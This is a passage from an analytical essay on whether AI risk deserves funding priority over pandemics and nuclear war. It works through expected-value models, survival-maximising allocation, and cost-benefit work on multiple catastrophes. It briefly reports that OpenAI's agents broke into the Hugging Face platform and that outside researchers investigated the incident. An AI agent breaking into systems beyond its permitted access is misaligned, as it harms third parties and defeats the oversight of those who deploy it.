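Private grants are a poor guide to how neglected biosecurity is, because governments spend far more. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites the Biden administration's 2023 budget, which requested $88.2 billion over five years to reduce biological risks, and $20 million in US National Science Foundation grants for AI safety research. A budget request isn't money spent, but this one is far larger than the AI safety grants.

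Foundations have cut their funding for work on nuclear risk. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* (2022), a prediction-market question that cites the Peace and Security Funding Map, reports grants of $83.7 million in 2018 and $27.2 million in 2021. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest funders, then left the field. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected a funding gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, even with new donors. Demand for grants remains high. A new consortium of funders received nearly 500 applications to its first open call and funded 12 of them (Carnegie Corporation, *Twelve organizations receive $5.4 million in grants*, 2026). Governments pay for most nuclear security work, so the fall in grants mainly affects independent research and advocacy. Among private donors, though, nuclear risk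 is now arguably more neglected than AI.

AI safety may receive more funding. AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive in TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, but this figure covers all causes and depends on OpenAI and Anthropic listing their shares. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That total also covers health, jobs and community programmes, and the foundation has not specified how much is for AI safety.

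In PierreChuzeville's base case, the money available for AI safety rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the field could use only $920 million well. The 2027 figure is already less than half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, so the model is not a reliable forecast. It does illustrate how quickly AI safety can stop being neglected, which would remove much of the case for giving it the next dollar. The case for adding another capable person may not weaken as much, since Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its own work and that promising projects outnumber the people able to run them.

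### Whether spending reduces the risks

What the money achieves is much harder to find out. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving in late 2025. In 2026 its chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. TNW calls the result the closest thing to an independent audit of a leading laboratory's worst incident. The grant bought useful scrutiny, but nobody knows how many percentage points that scrutiny takes off existential risk. Saeri and colleagues' study did not estimate the cost of the risk reductions its experts expected.

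To reduce the risk of nuclear war, Shulman and Thornley recommend measures such as taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert and keeping AI out of nuclear command systems. They acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects of such measures.

The evidence is better for pandemics, at least those of a familiar size. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, which suggests an annual probability of about 1%. One estimate put COVID-19's cost to the United States at $16 trillion. A programme that lowered the annual probability to 0.8% would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year to the country, and Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures cost less than that. The size of the reduction is still their judgement, but the starting probability is based on the frequency of past pandemics.

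None of this shows how much the same measures would reduce the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone. The funder's best evidence is about the smaller catastrophes, which matter least to her if x is large. She has to compare the two programmes' effects on extinction mostly by guesswork.

### When the danger never ends

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a very dangerous world may weaken rather than strengthen the case for reducing existential risk, because a civilisation in constant danger probably has a short future to protect.

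His starting point is a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In this model every century of human existence has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing valuable happens after extinction. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

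If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose a programme lowers the risk in this century alone. If humanity survives the century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. Each percentage point of risk removed is therefore worth 0.01v/r, which is a twentieth of a century's value when r is 20% and five centuries' value when r is 0.2%. If the programme instead removes a fixed fraction f of this century's risk, r cancels out and the programme is worth fv, so halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk.

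Thorstad finds the same pattern when he relaxes the assumptions. Later centuries may be more valuable, for instance because more people live in them. If a century's value grows in proportion to time, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century at r = 20%, but 50 centuries at r = 0.2%. If it grows with the square of time, the same reduction is worth 4.5 centuries and 49,950 centuries respectively. If every century has equal value, even a programme that removed a tenth of the risk in every century would be worth only five-ninths of a century at r = 20%.

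We can use his model to work out x in the running example. Suppose the loss from G is a tenth of one century's value and the loss from X is v/r. Then x = 10/r, so a continuing risk of 20% per century makes x equal to 50. This is well above 12.5, so programme A is still better. Programme B would be better only if the continuing risk were above 80%.

Pessimism about continuing risk can still change the ranking if the AI programme is less effective. If programme A cut the chance of X by only 0.03 points, x would have to exceed 100 for A to come out ahead. A continuing risk of 5% gives an x of 200, which favours programme A, while a risk of 20% gives an x of 50, which favours programme B. Thorstad argues against the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more valuable than, say, reducing poverty, and his model weakens that claim more than it weakens AI's ranking among catastrophic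 risks.

### The time of perils

People who think the risk is high can reply that it won't stay high. On this view, which Sagan popularised, humanity is passing through a "time of perils" in which it can destroy itself with new technology, but if it learns to manage the danger, it will be fairly safe afterwards.

Suppose that the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level s. A programme that removes a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

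fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f·r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹·v(1 − s)/s.

The first part is the gain during the perilous period and can't exceed one century's value. The second part is the gain from a better chance of reaching the safe period, and it can be very large. For r = 20% and a programme that removes a tenth of this century's risk, Thorstad calculates the following values, in centuries:

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
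|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If the risk never fell, the programme would be worth 0.1 centuries. The reply works only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low. Both conditions are predictions about the future, and a high estimate of today's risk supports neither. If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology might make the future even more dangerous.

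Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a safe period, one of which is that humanity will grow wiser. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire collective virtues such as patience and unity, but Thorstad sees no mechanism strong enough to bring about a safe period this way. He argues that even perfect unity would raise a large country's reasons to reduce existential risk at most twentyfold, since several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people.

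Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that societies should spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose. In his economic model, this can drive existential risk towards zero. Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's argument probably the best of the three, but he objects that risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas the pessimists mostly fear new technology. The model also assumes that society divides its resources optimally, but countries tend to underspend on safety that benefits everyone, since each would rather leave the cost to others.

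The last reason is space settlement, which would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these make up very little of the total risk in Ord's estimates. A colony on Mars would offer far less protection against a hostile AI, or against a pathogen that people could carry there.

Thorstad leaves out one relevant argument, that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils by managing the other dangers. He says it raises too many questions to settle in his paper.

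Thorstad's objections make a safe period less probable, but an improbable scenario can still contribute a lot to expected value. Suppose that a funder sees only a 1% chance that the perils last two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01%. That possibility alone makes the programme worth 1.6 centuries, sixteen times its value if the risk never falls. The case for reducing existential risk may therefore survive his objections, but it would then rest mostly on a scenario that the funder thinks very unlikely.

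However, a safe future raises the value of surviving this century whether the danger comes from AI or a virus, so it is not a reason to put AI ahead of other existential risks.

### A case that needs no far future

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on catastrophic risks even if future generations don't count at all. They use the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution:

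1. A set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. The measures would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley use "global catastrophe" for an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which is much worse than G.
3. Such an event would kill at least five-ninths of a world population below 9 billion. Each American's risk of death therefore falls by at least 0.055 points. In a population of 330 million, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
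4. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at between $7 million and $16.5 million. These figures come from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At $7 million each, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and loses 7% of its value each year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures throughout. They think a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk is more likely. If they assume that reduction, value each life at $11.8 million and use a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

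The argument depends almost entirely on the second step. To support it, they ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the figure is still a judgement. With their cautious figures for everything else, the measures would fail the test if they lowered the risk by less than about 0.062 percentage points.

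This is a good argument for spending more on catastrophic risks in general, but it doesn't put AI first. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that they itemise, about $300 billion is for biosecurity and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. At their cautious prices, the AI spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. By the same standard, the biosecurity spending has to lower that chance by about thirty times as much, though it also brings large benefits by preventing pandemics like COVID-19.

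Passing this test is different from being the best use of money. A government can fund every programme whose benefits exceed its costs, but a funder with a fixed budget needs to know which gives the most benefit per dollar. For that she would need a separate risk reduction for each part, and Shulman and Thornley give only one for the whole set. (Prices based on small changes in risk also become less suitable for programmes large enough to affect the economy, a problem for the next section.)

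### AI's effects on other risks

Some people think that AI deserves priority because it affects every other risk. A safe and capable AI might help to design vaccines or detect attacks, while an unsafe one might help terrorists. Any risk might affect others, so a criterion can account for these effects without naming AI. To do this, we add up the changes that a programme causes in the probability of each catastrophe.

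Suppose programme A develops safeguards that stop AI systems from helping people make pathogens, and so also lowers the chance that a pandemic causes G by 0.2 percentage points. Its value becomes 0.001x + 0.002, and the break-even ratio falls from 12.5 to 10. With any larger side benefit, programme A would have the higher expected value even if only present lives count.

The side effect could also be harmful. If the research made AI systems more useful and companies released them sooner, it might raise the chance of G by 0.2 points, and the break-even ratio would rise to 15.

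Current AI appears both to raise and to reduce biological risk. In a call for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving warns that AI could make new biological weapons easier to produce. AI models now outperform most experts on written tests in subjects such as virology, but they have so far helped novices only a little with laboratory work. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access to the company's GPT-Rosalind model for vetted developers and US government partners. OpenAI believes that such tools should favour defenders, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

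Cyber risk is similar. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), OpenAI will offer AI tools, training and technical help to operators of essential services, because it and other technology companies expect more attacks that use AI. It announced this less than two months after its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

The relevant effects for the funder are those of her programme. If companies will build powerful AI for biodefence anyway, its benefits count in favour of funding AI safety only to the extent that her money makes them more likely, for example by averting a disaster that would have prevented them.

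This also limits the argument that safe AI would end the time of perils. Preventing extinction from AI may lead to a world in which AI protects people from everything else, but so may preventing extinction from a pandemic. The survivors of the pandemic would still face the danger from AI, but if that danger is 5%, as in the running example, their future is worth only about 5% less than that of people who have already survived the arrival of advanced AI.

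Risks other than AI also affect other risks. 80,000 Hours notes that climate change could destabilise the world and make nuclear conflict more likely. Shulman and Thornley note that rivalry between countries may lead them to build advanced AI with too little care, so a programme that improves relations between nuclear powers might also reduce AI risk. A funder who counts such effects for programme A has to count them for competing programmes too.

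### Timing

The other feature is urgency. Coefficient Giving argues that AI safety needs money now because AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years and organisations take time to hire and plan. Money received today is therefore worth more to these organisations than money received in two years.

If the funder has only one budget to spend, urgency doesn't affect her choice, because the risk reductions in the example already describe what each programme achieves if she pays for it now. Urgency matters when she can fund one programme now and the other later. She should then compare how much less each programme would reduce risk if she delayed it.

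Suppose she will have a second budget of the same size in ten years, and that only present lives count. Programme B prevents 9.6 million expected deaths if she funds it now, but a tenth fewer if she funds it later. Programme A prevents 8 million if she funds it before advanced AI arrives, and none if she funds it afterwards. Let q be the probability that advanced AI arrives within the ten years.

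- If she funds A first, the two programmes together prevent 8 + 8.64 = 16.64 million expected deaths.
- If she funds B first, they prevent 9.6 + 8(1 − q) million.

Funding A first is better when q is above 12%. Urgency can therefore be a reason to put AI first, even for someone who thinks pandemic work saves more lives.

Waiting may also let the same money achieve more, because in ten years researchers may know much more about how advanced AI systems work. If programme A would be twice as effective later, provided that AI has not arrived, funding it first is better only if q is above 56%. Shulman and Thornley mention that the critical period for AI may be more than a decade away, which would lower q. On the other hand, if the expected wave of donations does reach AI safety, other donors may pay for programme A by then, in which case the funder's second budget would be better spent elsewhere.

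## Can catastrophes be ranked one at a time?

So far the funder has compared programmes by working out what each achieves by itself. This assumes that a programme does the same amount of good whatever else she or anyone else funds. The assumption can fail when several dangers could each kill everyone. It can also fail when people would survive the catastrophes but preventing them would make society noticeably poorer.

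### Humanity has to survive every risk

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, consider a decision-maker who wants to maximise the probability that humanity survives, much as maxipok recommends. They assume the risks are independent, so the probability of surviving all of them is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one.

Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another. One programme would raise the 4% to 9%, and another would raise the 40% to 80%. The second adds eight times as many percentage points, but the first is better because it raises the chance of surviving both dangers to 3.6% (9% × 40%), while the second raises it to only 3.2% (4% × 80%). The first programme multiplies humanity's chance of survival by 2.25 and the second multiplies it by 2.

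Now let the funder divide a budget T among several risks. For each risk i, sᵢ is the probability of surviving it without further spending, vᵢ is the amount she spends on it, and aᵢ is its "addressability", the increase in the survival probability per unit of money. She wants to maximise

S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × …

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing which allocation is best. The gain in log S from the next dollar spent on risk i is then

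aᵢ / (sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ) = 1 / (sᵢ/aᵢ + vᵢ).

The next dollar therefore does the most good where sᵢ/aᵢ + vᵢ is smallest. Elga and colleagues call sᵢ/aᵢ the "complacency" of a risk, cᵢ. It is low when survival is unlikely or money is effective.

The funder starts with the risk of lowest complacency and spends on it until c + v has risen to the complacency of the next risk. She then divides further money equally between those two until they reach the third, and continues in this way until the budget runs out. If k risks end up with money, and c̄ is their average complacency, each of them receives

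vᵢ = T/k + (c̄ − cᵢ).

All other risks receive nothing. To find k, she counts up from the risk with the lowest complacency and stops at the largest number of risks for which the formula still gives each a positive amount.

With a budget of 1 and two risks, where s = (0.5, 0.6) and a = (0.4, 0.35), the complacencies are 1.25 and about 1.71. The first 46% of the budget goes to risk 1, which brings the two level, and each risk gets half of the rest. The final shares are about 0.73 and 0.27.

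| Allocation | Survive risk 1 | Survive risk 2 | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Everything on risk 1 | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Everything on risk 2 | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Equal shares | 70% | 77.5% | 54.3% |
| 0.73 and 0.27 | 79.3% | 69.4% | 55.0% |

If a third risk with a complacency of 1.5 joins the list, risk 2's share falls from 27% to 11%, even though risk 2 is as dangerous and as easy to reduce as before, so nobody can work out the right share for a risk by studying that risk alone.

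### How much the size of the danger matters

In the running example, the baseline probabilities had no effect on which programme was better, because we assumed that at most one of the catastrophes happens. If the risks are independent, the baselines do matter, since a percentage point off one risk is worth something only if humanity also survives the others. The value of a point is proportional to 1/s:

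| Chance that the risk kills everyone | Value of removing one point (0.5% risk = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 |
| 5% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.24 |
| 50% | 1.99 |
| 90% | 9.95 |

Lowering a 5% risk by a given number of percentage points is thus worth about 5% more than lowering a 0.5% risk by the same number. The same reduction in a 50% risk is worth about twice as much as in the 0.5% risk. When the probabilities are low, their starting levels hardly affect which risk to reduce.

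Suppose that AI and pandemic risks are independent in the running example, and that the funder cares only about preventing an existential catastrophe. Programme B cuts the chance that a pandemic causes one by 0.02 percentage points. Programme A is then better if it cuts the chance that AI causes one by more than 0.0191 points, rather than 0.02. If AI had a 50% chance of causing one, a cut of about 0.01 points would be enough.

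This makes some disagreements about AI less important than they look. If the Forecasting Research Institute's worried group (20%) and sceptical group (0.12%) agreed on how many percentage points of risk a programme removes, the worried group would value it only about 25% more, relative to work on other risks. The two groups might well disagree about the points too. But someone who thinks that AI will almost certainly kill everyone has a strong reason, within this model, to put AI first.

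The model also assumes that returns are linear, so that the last dollar spent on a risk achieves as much as the first. Elga and colleagues admit that this is usually unrealistic, and the running example shows the problem. If one budget is the unit of money, the complacency is 0.95/0.001 = 950 for AI and 0.995/0.0002 = 4,975 for pandemics. Under the formula, the funder should spend over 4,000 budgets on AI before she spends anything on pandemics. But at the assumed rate, 50 budgets would remove the whole 5% AI risk, and the best opportunities would be gone long before that.

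With diminishing returns, a funder should spend her next dollar on the risk where the current reduction per dollar, divided by the current probability of surviving that risk, is greatest. When all the risks are small, this is nearly the same as comparing percentage points of risk reduction per dollar. Diminishing returns then give her a good reason to divide her money, and the fact that overall survival is a product of the separate survival probabilities adds very little to that reason.

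The independence of these risks is just as questionable. The same careless governments might mishandle both AI and pathogens, and AI would then destroy some of the worlds that a programme against pandemics had saved. In the extreme case, a pandemic would kill everyone only in worlds that AI was going to end anyway, so preventing it would not improve humanity's chance of survival. AI's effects on other risks create similar dependencies.

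### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues also tested whether people allocate money in this way. They asked US participants to imagine running an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, with $100 million to divide among three independent disasters. Participants saw the probability of each disaster and how far spending the whole budget on it would lower that probability. Their aim was to minimise the chance that any of the three happened. After passing a comprehension test, each person did six tasks from a set of 120.

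The results cover 2,072 people: 783 in the first experiment and 1,289 in the second. In the first experiment, participants made two systematic errors.

The participants spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured evenness with entropy, which is 0 when one risk gets everything and about 1.10 when three risks get equal shares. Entropy averaged 1.03 for the participants' allocations and 0.83 for the best allocations. People show a similar tendency when they divide their retirement savings equally among whatever funds are on offer.

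Participants also gave too little extra money to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive, though they responded fairly well to addressability. Elga and colleagues fitted the same simple model to the participants' choices and to the best allocations. Addressability had a weight of 2.39 in the participants' choices and 2.98 in the best allocations, while the probability of survival had weights of 0.97 and 3.63. Maximising the sum of the survival probabilities would have meant putting all the money on the most addressable risk, and most participants did nothing like that, so they had not made that mistake.

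The second experiment presented the same tasks in two other ways. One group saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. Another also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance, which is almost the answer to the problem. Neither version helped. The second confused people, and 59% failed an attention check, compared with about 34% in the other groups. Even those who passed it after seeing the second version did no better.

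The participants were members of the public, and Elga and colleagues recommend repeating the study with policymakers. The tasks also used survival probabilities as low as 1%, where neglecting the baseline is a serious mistake, but it would matter very little for risks of a few per cent. Spreading money too evenly can be a serious mistake at any level of risk, and it might lead a committee to give AI and pandemics similar budgets merely because both are on its list.

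### When averting one catastrophe makes another too expensive

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) studies disasters that leave survivors. It measures the benefit of averting a disaster by society's willingness to pay, the largest fraction of consumption that society would permanently give up to avert it. The cost is the fraction society would actually have to give up. The usual cost-benefit rule of funding every project whose benefit exceeds its cost works for a dam, but it can fail for projects that take several per cent of everyone's consumption, because each one makes further sacrifices more painful.

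Their simplest example has two periods and two catastrophes. Consumption is 1 today and would be 1 later if neither catastrophe happened. Each catastrophe is certain to happen unless society averts it, and each halves later consumption. The utility of consumption C is −1/C, so an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone with half as much to spend. Averting a catastrophe costs 35% of consumption in both periods.

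| Society averts | Later consumption, before costs | Welfare if averting is free | Welfare at the actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | −5 | −5 |
| One | 0.5 | −3 | −4.62 |
| Both | 1 | −2 | −4.73 |

Averting either of the two identical catastrophes would cost society 35% of its consumption, and society would give up as much as 40% to avert either one alone. But it should avert only one, because after paying for the first, it would give up at most a third of its remaining consumption to avert the second, which is less than the 35% cost. Since the catastrophes are identical, no feature of either could explain why society should avert one and not the other.

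In this example, society would give up 40% of its consumption to avert either catastrophe but only 60% to avert both, so the separate figures do not add up. If only one catastrophe existed, society would give up 33% to avert it. The danger of the other raises this to 40%, because a further loss would hurt people more if they may also become poor for another reason.

### Benefits add, but costs multiply

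Martin and Pindyck's full model has many types of catastrophe, which strike at random and may strike repeatedly. Each strike permanently lowers consumption by some random fraction. The parameter η (eta) measures risk aversion, meaning how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Let wᵢ be the willingness to pay to eliminate catastrophe i, and τᵢ the cost as a fraction of consumption. For η above 1, they convert both into utility terms:

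Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1 and Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−η) − 1.

Society should then choose the set of catastrophes that maximises

(1 + the sum of the Bᵢ) / (the product of the (1 + Kᵢ)).

The benefits of averting several catastrophes add, but the costs multiply. If society has already decided to avert catastrophe 1, it should avert catastrophe 2 as well only if the second project's benefit-cost ratio, B₂/K₂, is greater than 1 + B₁. The larger the benefit of the first project, the higher this ratio must be. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), this effect disappears and the ordinary cost-benefit rule applies.

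One of their cases has three catastrophes. The largest has B = 1 and K = 0.5, and the other two each have B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. With η = 2, society would pay up to half its consumption to avert the largest, and averting it would cost a third of consumption. Society would pay up to 37.5% to avert either of the others, and averting each would cost 20%.

| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Score |
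|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One smaller | 1.6 / 1.25 | 1.28 |
| The largest | 2 / 1.5 | 1.33 |
| All three | 3.2 / (1.5 × 1.25 × 1.25) | 1.37 |
| The largest and one smaller | 2.6 / (1.5 × 1.25) | 1.39 |
| Both smaller | 2.2 / (1.25 × 1.25) | 1.41 |

If society could avert only one catastrophe, it should choose the largest, but the best set of catastrophes to avert does not include it. Someone who adds one project at a time, starting with the top priority, will avert the largest and one of the smaller ones, then stop because averting the third as well would make matters worse. Her score is 1.39, and she never finds the best set. Dealing with the worst threat first can therefore be a mistake even when the worst threat has been correctly identified.

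### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven real dangers. They have good data for floods, storms and earthquakes, but they call the other figures speculative. For example, they know of no estimate of the cost of preventing pandemics, so they use a best guess of 2% of consumption.

| Catastrophe | Chance per year | Average loss of consumption | Cost of averting | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Avert? | Willingness to pay, η = 4 | Avert? |
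|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 2% | 17.5% | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.4% | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4% | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 4% | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
| Floods | 17% | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 14% | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

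(The chances are average rates, and the losses are rounded.)

All seven catastrophes pass an ordinary cost-benefit test at both levels of risk aversion (η = 2 and η = 4). At η = 2, however, society should avert all of them except climate catastrophe and earthquakes. At η = 4, it should avert climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Higher risk aversion gives more weight to rare events with large impacts, but it also makes each additional cost harder to bear. If risk aversion rises far enough while the costs and willingness to pay stay fixed, society should avert exactly one catastrophe.

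The amounts society would pay to avert each of the seven catastrophes separately add up to about 46% of consumption at η = 2 and 91% at η = 4, but it would pay only 34% and 44%, respectively, to avert all seven together. An advocate who values averting one catastrophe in isolation therefore arrives at an amount that society could not pay for every catastrophe at once.

### Why extinction does not fit this model

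AI is not among the seven catastrophes. Martin and Pindyck say they ignore several much less likely dangers, including nuclear war and asteroids, and they don't list AI among those either. Adding a row for human extinction would not work, for several reasons.

Martin and Pindyck model catastrophes that can recur in a society that goes on consuming, whereas extinction happens once. They treat one-off catastrophes in an appendix, but the utility function causes a deeper problem. When η is above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If extinction means zero consumption, any chance of it makes expected utility minus infinity. Programmes A and B both leave some chance of X, so the model could not rank them. To prevent such results, Martin and Pindyck have to assume that very large losses are rare enough.

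Giving extinction a utility of zero instead doesn't help. Every level of consumption has a negative utility in the formula, so extinction would come out better than any life.

Converting deaths into lost consumption creates a further difficulty. Martin and Pindyck multiply the share of people killed by five, so a pandemic that kills 3.5% of people counts as a 17.5% fall in consumption. At that rate G, which kills a tenth of humanity, counts as a loss of half of all consumption. An event that killed a fifth would count as a loss of all consumption, so worse events could not count as a greater loss.

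The effect of background risk also depends on whether it is a risk of extinction. In Martin and Pindyck's model, the risk of other catastrophes raises the value of averting a given catastrophe, because the others may leave the survivors poor. A background risk of extinction lowers that value, as in Thorstad's model.

### What it would be worth to avert an AI catastrophe

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) change the model to include extinction from AI. They assign zero utility to extinction and positive utility to being alive above a subsistence level of consumption. They then ask what a benevolent planner would pay to remove the danger from transformative AI, which they define as AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task.

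With logarithmic utility, a 3% discount rate and 30% annual growth after AI takes over, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In this case their calculation reduces to a short formula. If p is the probability of extinction, C is today's consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, g is the growth rate and ρ is the discount rate, the share of consumption worth giving up is

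1 − e^(−p(log C + g/ρ)).

The published results imply that C is about 47,000, meaning that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they would need for life to be just worth living. If C were 100, the answer would fall from 87.5% to 77%, and if growth were also only 5%, it would fall to 47%. These are still enormous sums, but they depend heavily on the level of consumption at which the model assumes life is just worth living, which nobody can reliably measure.

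Growiec and Prettner also ask how much risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept for faster growth. At their preferred level of risk aversion (1.5), she would build transformative AI only if the risk were below 0.28%. With logarithmic utility she would accept a risk of up to 45%, and with a risk aversion of 2 only about 0.001%. They acknowledge that these results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion, and that studies of how individuals save and spend may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat the chance of its own extinction.

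Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value each existing life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. If the risk is spread over twenty years, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, provided the spending is effective. In most of the scenarios Jones models, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year even if future generations are given no weight.

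For comparison, Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This shows that a country can bear such a cost when the danger is visible, but people may not agree to pay as much each year against a danger that many of them doubt.

Prices for small risks become unreliable when applied to risks this large. Multiplying $10 million by a 10% risk gives $1 million per person, which few people could pay. Growiec and Prettner's formula avoids this problem because the share of income given up can never reach 100%. But Shulman and Thornley object to one argument from the value of future generations on the grounds that a democratic government cannot adopt a policy that demands extreme sacrifices from its voters. The same political objection applies to a planner who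 gives up most of everyone's income.

Willingness to pay is also only an upper limit on what a given reduction in risk is worth. It does not show whether anyone can provide that reduction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world underinvests colossally in AI safety, but this follows only if more money would reduce the risk, which their model assumes.

The estimates also do not put AI ahead of other risks, because the formula does not identify the cause of extinction. The planner would give up the same 87.5% to remove an equal danger from an engineered virus that threatened the same prosperous future, and she could not give up that much for both. The two dangers may also overlap. According to Gilson (2026), one of the two worst cases that Jones describes is someone using AI to make a supervirus.

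### What remains of a ranking

Elga and colleagues' rule and Martin and Pindyck's rule both maximise expected utility. In the first, survival has a utility of 1 and extinction 0, so expected utility is the probability of survival. In the second, utility depends on consumption. A funder can accept expected utility completely and still have no fixed priority ranking of risks.

A partial order returns when she can buy any fraction of a programme. Complacency shows which existential risk should get the first dollar, though the order may change as she spends. Martin and Pindyck examine a similar case, where eliminating a catastrophe costs the same in two steps as in one. Society can then rank catastrophes by B/log(1 + K) and work down the list. In their three-catastrophe example, the two smaller ones come first, at 2.69 each against 2.47 for the largest. Society should eliminate both and then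 remove about 27% of the largest. How far down the list it should go depends on the benefits of everything above the stopping point.

Even this order depends on risk aversion (η). Among the seven dangers, storms rank above climate catastrophe at η = 2 and below it at η = 4.

How much this matters depends on how much the funder would spend. A foundation with $100 million cannot noticeably change the world's consumption, so Martin and Pindyck's effect is negligible for it. It can compare programmes by what the next dollar would achieve, as long as it takes account of what others already fund. Even Shulman and Thornley's ten-year package of measures would cost only about 0.15% of American GDP a year, which is small enough for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Jones's 5% of GDP is too large for that, so a government considering it would have to compare whole packages.

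Because people handle separate programmes so badly, Elga and colleagues likewise suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets for existential risks, each with an estimate of the total risk that would remain. One budget might give most of the money to AI, and another might divide it equally between AI and pandemics. At a particular level of spending, it can be true that AI should get the next dollar, but whether AI should get the largest share depends on the whole budget, so facts about AI alone cannot establish it.

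## Do precautionary rules and probability thresholds put AI first?

Under expected value, a large enough cut in the chance of G can make up for a slightly higher chance of X. Precautionary rules restrict such trade-offs when a catastrophe is possible. Under the best-known statement, in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, considers this close to a truism, since no reasonable rule would require full certainty first. The funder also needs a more exact rule to choose between programmes A and B, because both guard against serious and irreversible damage.

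### Looking only at the worst outcome

Under maximin, she chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. She has to rank the outcomes but doesn't need their probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which one option is worth 7 or 6 and another is worth 15 or 5. She would choose the first because 6 is more than 5, even if the second had a 99% chance of being worth 15.

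Maximin gives no basis for choosing between programmes A and B, because everyone might die under either. This would still be true if programme A cut the chance that AI causes X from 5% to almost nothing, or even to zero, because a pandemic could still kill everyone. If spending money counts as a cost, maximin requires the funder to spend nothing, because extinction is slightly worse if the money has been spent.

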